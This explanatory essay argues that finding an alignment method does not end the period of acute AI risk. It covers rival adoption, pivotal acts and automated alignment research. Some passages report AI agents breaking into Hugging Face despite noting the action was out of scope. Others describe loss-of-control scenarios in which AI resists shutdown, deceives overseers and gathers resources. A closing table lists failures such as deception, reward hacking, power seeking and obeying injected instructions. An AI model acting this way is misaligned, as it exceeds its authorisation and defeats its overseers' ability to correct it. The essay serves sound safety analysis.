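# The gap between solving alignment and ending the period of acute AI risk

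## Why knowing how to align an AI does not stop others from building a dangerous one

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers worry about it most for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct or switch off such a system if it pursued something else. Several AI companies hope to solve the problem by handing much of the research to AI systems. If they succeed, they will know how to build a safe AI, but others will still be able to build an unsafe one. A rival might never learn the method or might decide not to use it, and everyone would bear the consequences of that rival's mistake. People who agree about the technical problem still disagree about what would have to happen after a method is found to end the danger.

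### The basic terms

The word "alignment" covers two aims, and an AI can meet one without the other. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles when its objectives conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He means value alignment when he discusses the long-term problem. Goal alignment is closer to obedience, so an aligned AI could run a huge phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer, an example from *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Below, "alignment" means obedience to instructions and intentions unless the text specifies value alignment.

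Small failures of alignment already happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents noting that the break-in was outside the intended scope and going ahead anyway. The feared catastrophe is the same kind of failure with far more capable systems. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, calls it "loss of control" in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In this scenario, AI systems resist shutdown, deceive their overseers and gather resources until they are the dominant actors on the planet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an objective that leaves out something important is enough to cause this, even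 if the systems hate no one.

The acute risk period is the time when some actor could cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by building or deploying a dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, used the phrase in a 2017 strategy outline. MIRI contrasted it with a later "stable period", when people could work out what they want from the long-run future without a deadline.

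Automated alignment research is alignment research done mostly by AI systems, under human direction or review. OpenAI's former Superalignment team made this its goal in 2023. According to Transformer, the team reasoned that humans cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are, so current techniques will not work for superintelligence, and people or AI systems will have to invent better ones.

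A developer adopts an alignment method only when it correctly applies the method to the systems it trains and deploys. Building an aligned system is usually more burdensome than building an unaligned one, and the extra burden is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits Paul Christiano with two responses, which are to get developers to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara explain that the tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a level where alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example near the high end. AI systems as capable as those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, so building only 2010-level AI would be perfectly safe. But the proposal is hopeless,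 because the benefits of more capable AI are so large that many actors would build it anyway.

### What "alignment is solved" can mean

Someone who announces that alignment is solved could be making any of four claims:

- A method exists.
- One developer has applied it.
- Every developer able to build a dangerous system applies it.
- No one can any longer cause the catastrophe.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and only the claim that no one can cause the catastrophe means the acute risk period is over. Much confusion comes from mistaking a weaker claim for that one.

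Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved when someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, with no loss of control so far. This definition concerns a single developer, and he says that meeting it is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control, even in the near term. A rogue AI might already be loose. The successful developer might have too little power compared with more reckless ones, or its method might not keep up in an ongoing race. He deliberately leaves "ending the acute risk period" out of his definition, partly to keep his subject technical and partly because ways of ending it that rely on heavy top-down control frighten him too.

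#### Whether a method exists

No lab claims to have solved alignment for superintelligence. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

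Some researchers are much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. These are forecasts, and nobody has tried the current strategies on a superintelligence. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

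Großmann doubts that a general solution is possible. He cites results in computer science showing that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it satisfies a given alignment property. As he acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and a method could still work well enough on the particular systems people build. Whether anyone will find such a method is an open question, but what follows assumes that someone does.

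#### From a method to one careful developer

Even the inventor of an alignment method may not use it if it is too expensive to implement or weakens the model too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the point that a safety technique has better prospects when it is simple to implement and does little harm to a model's general capabilities. The technique it studies does well on both counts, since it adds synthetic data to the model's existing training data and needs no new algorithm.

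An alignment method that is easy to adopt can still fail in use. Pachocki describes a weakness in all approaches that rely on what a model absorbs in pretraining, the early stage when it learns from vast quantities of text. If the developer then trains the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, the model can learn to bend its well-behaved reasoning towards whatever achieves them. So a developer could copy the method exactly, add heavy training of its own, and end up with a misaligned system that it believes is aligned.

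#### From one developer to all of them

Other developers cannot use a method they have not heard of. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rests much of his company's strategy on sharing its methods. Anthropic develops and publishes safety techniques that other companies can then adopt, and competition for staff and customers pushes them to match its practices. But alignment work and capability work overlap. Pachocki gives the example of training models on human feedback, which was an advance in alignment and was also key to making the early AI assistants. A company that publishes such a technique may help its competitors build better products, which gives it a commercial motive for secrecy and, if it thinks the competitors reckless, a safety motive as well.

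A rival that knows how to align an AI may still choose not to, especially if doing so would slow it down and it thinks it is in a race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by Axios, that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He was talking about a halt to development, but the same reasoning applies to any alignment method that delays its user by several months.

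A rival may also doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify the effort of avoiding it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about persuading such a developer, because almost every actor has a selfish reason not to lose control of its own AI. Better evidence about the risk might help, together with shared techniques that make caution easier. He is surely right about the motive, but specialists read the evidence very differently. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while Garriga-Alonso sees "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A developer who doesn't want to adopt a new method can find a qualified researcher who agrees with him.

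#### From universal adoption to safety

Even if every capable developer adopts the method and has a system that reliably does what it is told, a great deal still depends on who gives the instructions. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, alignment has not failed. Carlsmith uses nearly this example to mark the limits of what he means by a rogue AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AI of general human-level intelligence would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They also argue that this tradeoff between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse is avoidable in principle. Value alignment does not solve the problem of the cult, because although a system with good principles would refuse to help, the cult trains its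 own system and has no reason to give it good principles.

AI can also cause harm without anyone intending it. Großmann argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that systems that each behave as intended can still behave badly as a group, through competition and feedback between them. This harm may fall well short of an existential catastrophe, but it could happen even if every developer adopted alignment methods. And a promise from everyone who can build a dangerous system this year does not bind developers who first become able to build one next year.

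### An invented example with five developers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the total risk depends on a developer's rivals. Five developers are each building very powerful AI, and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the total risk is about 67%. An alignment method then becomes available that cuts the risk from any developer that adopts it to 1%.

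| Who uses the method | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No one | 67% |
| The leader | 59% |
| The leader and one rival | 50% |
| The leader and two rivals | 38% |
| The leader and three rivals | 23% |
| All five | 5% |

The leader has cut the risk from its own AI twentyfold, to 1%, but the total risk has fallen only slightly. Eliminating that last 1% would lower the total by less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the four developers who have changed nothing.

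Each developer that adopts the method raises its own chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.99, which multiplies the world's chance of survival by about 1.24. This adds more percentage points when the world's chance is already high, so the final adoption adds 18 points, compared with 8 for the leader's. Once four developers have adopted the method, the remaining risk is 23%, most of it from the holdout's 20%. The total risk can't fall below 20% however much safer the other four become.

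The model is crude, and some of its simplifications understate how much the leader can reduce the risk alone. For example, it treats all developers as equally capable. Suppose instead that the leader's systems are so far ahead that the leader carries a 50% risk and each of its rivals only 5%. The total before anyone adopts the method is again 59%, but it falls to 19% when the leader alone adopts it. A careless developer that is far behind therefore adds little risk until it catches up.

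The risks may not be independent either. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that protect one system, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation raises the risk in that case because a disaster requires every technique to fail. Among the five developers, a single failure is enough, so correlation lowers the risk. If the same conditions would cause all five to fail, the total risk starts at 20% instead of 67%. But it then stays at 20% even after the leader and three rivals adopt the method, and drops to 1% only when the holdout adopts it too.

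The calculation's most important omission is defence. It leaves out anything the leader's aligned AI might do to reduce the risk from others, which many people at the laboratories expect it to do. Amodei counts well-directed AI among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Pachocki wants it to secure infrastructure and counter rogue agents in real time, and calls the need for such defences the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If the leader's systems halved the risk from each rival, the total risk with only the leader aligned would fall from 59% to 35%. To match the 5% total under universal adoption, defence would have to cut the risk from each rival from 20% to about 1%, as much as if the rival had adopted the method itself, and nobody knows whether it can.

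The example treats the danger as a single event, but developers train new systems every year, so the risk accumulates. If all five use the method and each still carries a 1% risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 39%. If one of the five doesn't use it and carries a 20% risk every year, the chance is 93%. Universal adoption of a very good method would therefore not end the acute risk period unless the yearly risk also kept falling or something removed the ability to cause the catastrophe. In 2017 MIRI put its hopes in a technology that could remove that ability.

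## MIRI's 2017 strategy and the pivotal act

In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI arrived at that hope by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It asked what would most likely have to come just before that future, and repeated the question for each answer until it reached something people could already work on. This produced a chain of eight steps. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

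1. Humanity works out what a very good long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To avoid locking in mistakes, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement.
3. The stable period can begin only once the acute risk period has ended.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes some risk-mitigating technology.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is for task-directed AGI systems to develop it.
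6. Someone must therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI".
7. The project that builds it needs a technological lead and sound internal practices, and it must understand in detail how its system works.
8. Leading researchers must steer early towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

At least two readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI aimed its own research at step 8 and was not trying to build AGI.

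### Why the danger has to end first

MIRI thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about what the long-run future should look like. Anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision would probably choose the wrong one or carry it out badly. But if AGI might cause a catastrophe within decades, people had to act quickly. MIRI proposed removing the danger first and leaving permanent decisions until there was time to make them well.

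Alignment therefore comes up twice in the chain. At step 6, developers need an AGI aligned well enough to carry out a few tasks safely. MIRI left what it called "the full alignment problem", which concerns fully autonomous systems, to the stable period at step 2. On this view, the acute risk period ends before anyone has completely solved alignment. Solving the smaller problem isn't enough to end that period, because the aligned AGI must still be used to develop technology that stops anyone else from causing the catastrophe.

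MIRI did not name the technology, but thought there were several candidates. It expected AGI to arrive before any of them, and thought a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough to produce one of these technologies. A task-directed AGI carries out such tasks for its operators rather than pursuing some large goal of its own.

Some links are stronger than others. MIRI expected a risk-mitigating technology to be necessary, but it described AGI as only the most likely way to get one, and it acknowledged in a footnote that less likely paths deserve some resources too. A chain of likely links can also be unlikely as a whole. If, for illustration, five of the links each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. The list is therefore MIRI's best guess at what success would look like, and MIRI could make that guess while thinking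 success improbable.

### What the successful project would have to be like

"Minimal aligned AGI" means an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Some readers misread it as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and deploy at once. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to the minimum. Each extra capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. But he did not want developers to rely on the system being weak, because a good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than they intended.

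MIRI also thought the project itself would need strong security, the ability to keep its research private, enough money and staff, and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It would need "trustworthy command", which Bensinger explained as meaning that all the leaders understand how dangerous the work is, and that the non-technical leaders cannot interfere if the technical leaders decide to delete the code or abandon the project. It would also need a commitment to the common good, including enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that seemed good to its members. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

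Developers would also have to understand the system well enough to explain what each part was working on and why the parts were safe together. Nobody can explain today's large neural networks this way, which developers train on data instead of designing piece by piece. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so it wanted researchers to choose suitable designs early.

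Those delays look worse given an estimate by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Bensinger quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Yudkowsky expects that, in the best case, only a very few actors will have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could agree among themselves not to scale it to a lethal level. After that, too many actors will have it. In that time, a project would have to finish aligning its system, use it to develop something decisive, and put the result into effect. A project that needed several years to make its AGI safe would be too late. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the estimate, so it is best read as an expert's guess about how fast competitors catch up.

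Bensinger reported that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also led MIRI, felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. MIRI now puts its effort into a proposed international treaty. But its 2017 reasoning still shapes the debate, mostly through the term "pivotal act", its name for the action that would end the danger.

### What counts as a pivotal act

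That name is "pivotal act", which Yudkowsky defined in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where he wrote about alignment, as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the entry, researchers have used the term since late 2021 for good events that settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one. His examples include preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising and making some people qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. The second example shows that a pivotal act does not have to stop anybody directly.

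Yudkowsky wanted to keep the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it to include projects that turned out to matter less than they had hoped. He gives the example of a researcher with an AI safety grant who writes about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step might be true, but the paper would have a tiny effect on the arms race compared with everything else that affects it.

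An action is not pivotal if its benefit is only to add to something large and good that already has many other inputs, such as economic growth, international friendliness or mathematical knowledge. Curing cancer and proving a famous conjecture are not pivotal, because the world would face the same danger from AI afterwards.

Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A black ace is a catastrophe and a red ace is a good outcome, and the dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game. A card that prevented any more aces from appearing would obviously matter, as would one that let the game go on but raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

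Most people would consider reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point an enormous achievement, and the definition of a pivotal act doesn't contradict this. Yudkowsky objects to researchers who settle for small contributions without having looked for a large one.

People still used the term more broadly. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), LessWrong user Raemon objected to applying it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter made the objection more precise, arguing that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, if a plan would secure a good future provided that humanity survived for six years after AGI, a six-year delay would be enough. Without such a plan, the same danger returns when the delay ends.

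### Whether an automated alignment researcher would count

Two of Yudkowsky's examples concern research, and he classifies them differently. One is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, restricted to proving theorems chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This oracle would be very safe and would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but it would not solve alignment or stop everyone else from building AI. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count it as a pivotal act, though he allows that someone might think of a cleverer use for it.

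In his other example, an AI works out how to scan human brains, and its operators use it to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. This does count as a pivotal act, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. No one else would be thinking at that speed, and three months would give each researcher about 2,500 years to think and check the work.

Arbital doesn't classify an AI system that automates alignment research as pivotal or not, so the test has to be applied to it here. Such a system would be far more useful than the theorem oracle, because it could propose methods, run experiments and revise its ideas. But the uploaded researchers were pivotal because they were faster than everyone else, and a company that automates alignment research will probably have rivals automating their own research, including research into more powerful AI.

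A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival, and AI makes its alignment research 100 times faster. If the rival still works at human speed, the developer can do 50 years' worth of alignment research before the rival catches up. If AI also makes the rival 100 times faster, the rival closes the gap in less than two days, and the developer gets through only six months' worth of research. The amount of research that fits into the lead is

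lead × (speed-up of alignment research ÷ speed-up of the rival's work),

so automation helps only as far as it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the competition. For the uploaded researchers the ratio is 10,000 to 1. For automated research at several competing companies it could be close to 1, or below it if AI turns out to be better at building powerful systems than at making them safe. The formula ignores experiments that take a fixed amount of time, and it assumes that rivals don't slow down of their own accord.

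If the research succeeds anyway, its effect depends on who adopts the results. In the earlier example with five developers, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 33% to 41% if only the leader uses the new method, and to 95% if all five do. An increase to 95% is comparable to changing most of the black aces to red, and would surely count as pivotal. An increase of eight points is very valuable, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

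So automated alignment research on its own is closer to the theorem oracle than to a pivotal act. It could become pivotal by giving one careful project a very large speed-up relative to others, or by producing a method that every developer adopts. The same AI system might also help design a technology that ends the risk period, as in step 5 of MIRI's chain. In that case the technology would be pivotal, and the alignment research would have made it safe to ask the system for it.

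### Applying the knowledge or spreading it

In the 2022 discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the commenter Mitchell Porter interpreted the acute risk period in MIRI's 2017 chain as the time when people don't know how to align AI, and the stable period as the time after alignment theory has matured. Bensinger corrected him, saying that knowing how to align an AI does not end the acute risk period, "since humanity then has to actually apply this knowledge" by building an aligned AGI and using it for a pivotal act.

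Bensinger had in mind a limited kind of alignment, which he called "strawberry alignment" after a test task in which an AGI must place two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. This is a demanding form of obedience. He contrasted it with the most ambitious form of value alignment, which is aligning an AI to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), or roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bensinger thought the easier kind was still the main obstacle, and he would give humanity "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing if people knew how to do it. He therefore placed a high value on the research, but double-digit odds can be as low as 10%, so he evidently thought a great deal could still go wrong afterwards.

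Porter asked how anyone could keep the whole world from building unsafe AGI during the stable period. Yudkowsky answered with a deliberately extreme example, disabling the large computing clusters that AI needs, and added that he would not do it. He has said elsewhere that he uses such examples to convey how much power the task requires. Politicians, and perhaps even effective altruists, would not discuss any act he considers strong enough.

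This confirmed Porter's fears. He described MIRI's aim as designing an AI "that can take over the world without killing anyone" and then deciding what to do with unlimited power. He preferred to work out the theory of CEV before AGI exists and spread it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first already knows what to do with it. He admitted that both plans were utopian. His requires flawed people to solve a very hard problem in advance, and MIRI's requires them to hold enormous power for years without misusing it.

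Bensinger mainly objected that there was too little time for Porter's plan. He said he could imagine supporting it if AGI were more than 200 years away, but he was thinking of timelines such as 8 or 25 years. He considered it overwhelmingly likely that people would be able to build AGI before they could give it the full range of human values, so they would need a way to survive in the meantime. A pivotal act would allow humanity to wait, though it would not have to if CEV proved easy. He also denied that Porter's plan was gentler, because an AI that acted immediately on humanity's extrapolated wishes would take just as much control of the world's future, with less time spent choosing a direction.

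He is right about that, and it makes the two plans more alike than they first appear. Porter's plan relies on the first AGI's good values to deal with every later AGI, while MIRI's relies on the restraint of the AGI's operators. The adoption problem is also acute for Porter's plan, because it needs the winner of the race to want to use a theory that someone else has published, and the winner might prefer an AI that simply obeys its owner.

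Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, challenged the assumption that the limited task is easier. She argued that the phrase "without undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity, whereas what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't come with a known set of preferences of that kind, and that extracting one for situations far outside all existing data would be much harder. Bensinger then made the more modest claim that even if the limited task were harder in theory, he could not imagine anyone getting a full version of CEV running within a few months or years of the first AGI. No experiment has settled which task is easier, and people's views on this largely determine which plan they consider reckless.

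Porter also doubted that a small group could hold the rest of the world back for long, regardless of how hard CEV is. He thought people could find other ways to do computation, and that those in charge would be tempted to use their AI for purposes unrelated to safety. Bensinger agreed that the situation would be fragile, but thought accepting the risk was better than dying. He said he had not heard a plausible alternative that dealt with the spread of AGI.

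### Critch's case against planning such an act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees with MIRI that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that if the first group builds a safe AGI and other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he disagrees that the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force, whether through sabotage, threats or campaigns of manipulation.

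One of his objections is that the intention does harm long before anyone can act on it. A company that plans to disable its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with the idea. Other institutions will not want to work with it. Its staff will begin to distrust colleagues who voice doubts. If the company ever gains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before someone else intervenes. Employees also change jobs, so competitors will find out about the plan. They will then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, race harder, and take more risks.

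In the five-developer example, the total risk was 59% when only the leader used the safe method and 67% when nobody did. If fear of the leader made the four rivals cut corners, and each one's risk rose from 20% to just over 24%, the total would go back up to 67%, cancelling out the leader's contribution. At 30% each, the total would reach 76%. A plan could therefore make the world more dangerous even if the AI behind it is perfectly aligned, although these numbers leave out the chance that the leader's act succeeds, which is the reason for planning it.

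MIRI's conditions make the problem worse in one respect. A project with tight security, private research, a large lead and a willingness to act decisively might be what MIRI hoped for, but a competitor or foreign government would have trouble telling it apart from a project seeking power for its own sake.

Critch's other objection is that nobody has to do everything alone. A company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders, who may then support regulation. He even favours developing ways to shut down runaway AI by disabling hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he calls this approach a pivotal process, in which many states and companies act separately to reach a pivotal outcome, the large change that makes the world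 safe. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed, installed or ran a part of it.

Critch argues that a process is safer than a pivotal act because it changes the world piece by piece, and more practical because it doesn't alarm everyone else. He doesn't predict that it will succeed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also rejects pivotal acts and hopes to reduce the danger gradually.

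Yudkowsky answers that no weak act is enough. As Critch quotes him, nobody has found anything an AGI could do that is weak enough to be safe by default yet strong enough to keep another AGI from destroying the world a year later. If such an act existed and didn't need great power, people could do it now. Critch calls this realisation important and takes it as a reason to keep that much power from any one institution, while for Yudkowsky it is a reason to work on aligning an AI that can use the power safely.

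In a comment on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky also criticized the immune system proposal directly. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in control would stay friendly to everyone else. He wrote that a plan can sound less frightening than his own examples merely because its author has left it vague. This is a strong reply to the immune system as Critch describes it, because someone must still use force against those who won't cooperate. Spreading the work over many institutions changes only who uses that force and perhaps whether people regard it as legitimate. The reply is weaker against pivotal processes in general, since it shows only that one sketch lacked detail.

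The claim that no single weak act is enough also leaves open whether many of them together could be. In the discussion of Raemon's post, one commenter compared AI safety with the safety of a nuclear power plant, which comes mostly from many layers of protection and very rarely from a heroic intervention. Another participant pointed out that many helpful-sounding plans would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. Both can be right, since small steps can add up without adding up to enough. Someone has to work out whether they would be enough, and Critch does not.

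A reader of Critch's first post came close to the real disagreement by commenting that people who favour pivotal acts mostly accept that they have serious drawbacks, but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions to do anything. The reader added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone but doesn't estimate how likely cooperation is, and his critics seldom estimate how much their intention to carry out a pivotal act would worsen the race. Without those estimates, the choice between a pivotal act and a pivotal process depends mainly on how much a person trusts governments.

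### Time pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg questions what a successful pivotal act would achieve. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, he imagines that a group of humans augmented to be smarter launches a "Limited AI" to remove all time pressure created by competitors, so that its designers can work calmly on the next system. He argues that they might still have little time, because pressure can also come from within the project.

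Such pressure could arise if the people in charge feared that they would lose power or that a faction with other values would take over. Each faction would then have a reason to settle the future before the others do. In one of his illustrations, the United Nations Security Council has authorised the AI, and voters around the world are to choose what its successor should aim at. Only one of the many proposals still has a flaw, and nobody has noticed it. If that proposal wins the political contest, humanity gently dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

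Cederborg first called the post *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*. He changed the title after a commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. The objection fails under Yudkowsky's definition, since an act can drastically improve the odds without buying ample time. But it reflects how often people use the term to mean a guaranteed period of calm.

Cederborg's argument applies to the link between steps 3 and 2 of MIRI's chain. MIRI held that the stable period requires an end to the acute risk, but never claimed that ending the risk would guarantee a stable period. Stopping every rival would prevent a catastrophe caused by a careless competitor, but the winners could still make the hasty, irreversible decision that MIRI wanted a stable period to avoid, and they would have an aligned and very powerful AI to carry it out. Cederborg concludes that researchers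 should start now on comparing the goals that someone might give such an AI, because the winners may not have time later.

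## The plan to automate alignment research and the objection that it postpones coordination

Lack of time is also the main reason for handing alignment research to AI systems. Human experts are few and slow, and if AI speeds up the rest of AI development, they may not finish the safety work before someone builds a dangerous system. Automation would remove that bottleneck, but any company could still ignore the results. Critics therefore say the plan only postpones the harder problem of getting competing developers to act together. Whether this criticism, called the deferral objection, is fair depends partly on what the plan's supporters have said about other developers, and at first they said very little.

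### How the plan developed

Jan Leike proposed the plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022), while working at OpenAI. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. He thought humans might never solve the whole problem unaided but could often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. An AI system could generate a million ideas, and people could look for the best one. A company short of researchers could then make progress by using more computing power.

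Leike also saw a danger that a system very similar to his MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because much of alignment research is the same work as ordinary machine-learning research. He expected companies to automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case his project would not change the overall pace. He wrote almost nothing about other developers and mentioned adoption only once, remarking that if people cannot judge an alignment proposal, they will also struggle to adopt proposals that humans come up with. This treats adoption as a matter of recognising a good method and leaves out companies that recognise one but don't want to pay for it.

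A few months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* made training AI to do alignment research one of the three pillars of the company's work. OpenAI said it wanted every AGI developer to use the world's best alignment techniques. According to a copy of the text posted as *OpenAI's alignment plans*, it promised to share its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". Sharing the research would let other developers learn the methods but would give them no new reason to use them.

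The plan became much more prominent in July 2023 with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, an amount that would be only 4% of the company's total if that total later grew fivefold.

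OpenAI said more about other developers this time. It listed "new institutions for governance" among the things needed to manage the risks, separately from alignment. It also counted helping to align other companies' models as an important part of the work, and said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it was solved. Sharing a method and winning agreement that it works would make adoption easier, but would not oblige anyone to adopt it. Presumably the new institutions would require adoption, but OpenAI did not describe them. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, and Leike now pursues the same goal at Anthropic.

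In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith redefines Leike's MVP as AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. If humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher, and its help might let them find a solution they couldn't have found alone. The plan doesn't require a handoff, in which humans stop playing any meaningful part in checking the research. People could keep supervising it and intervene only when they found a problem.

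Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Conceptual research is harder to automate because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, though automated experiments could help develop better ways to check it. Even then, a developer might give excellent AI researchers too little time or computing power. Carlsmith therefore considers capability restraint, meaning the ability to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it, "extremely important" even if automation succeeds, and doesn't claim that automated research can replace coordination.

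Some researchers doubt that automated alignment research would succeed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much of the work depends on judgements that people cannot reliably check.

### Anthropic's experiment

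In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which tested the part of the plan that is easiest to check. They asked AI agents to retrain existing models to reduce ten known faults. Benchmarks, or standard tests, already exist for all ten, so the researchers could use scores to judge whether a fix had worked. An earlier version on Anthropic's site was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

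| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model retrained (developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B (Alibaba) |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B (Alibaba) |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B (Alibaba) |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) |
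| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B (Google) |
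| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) |
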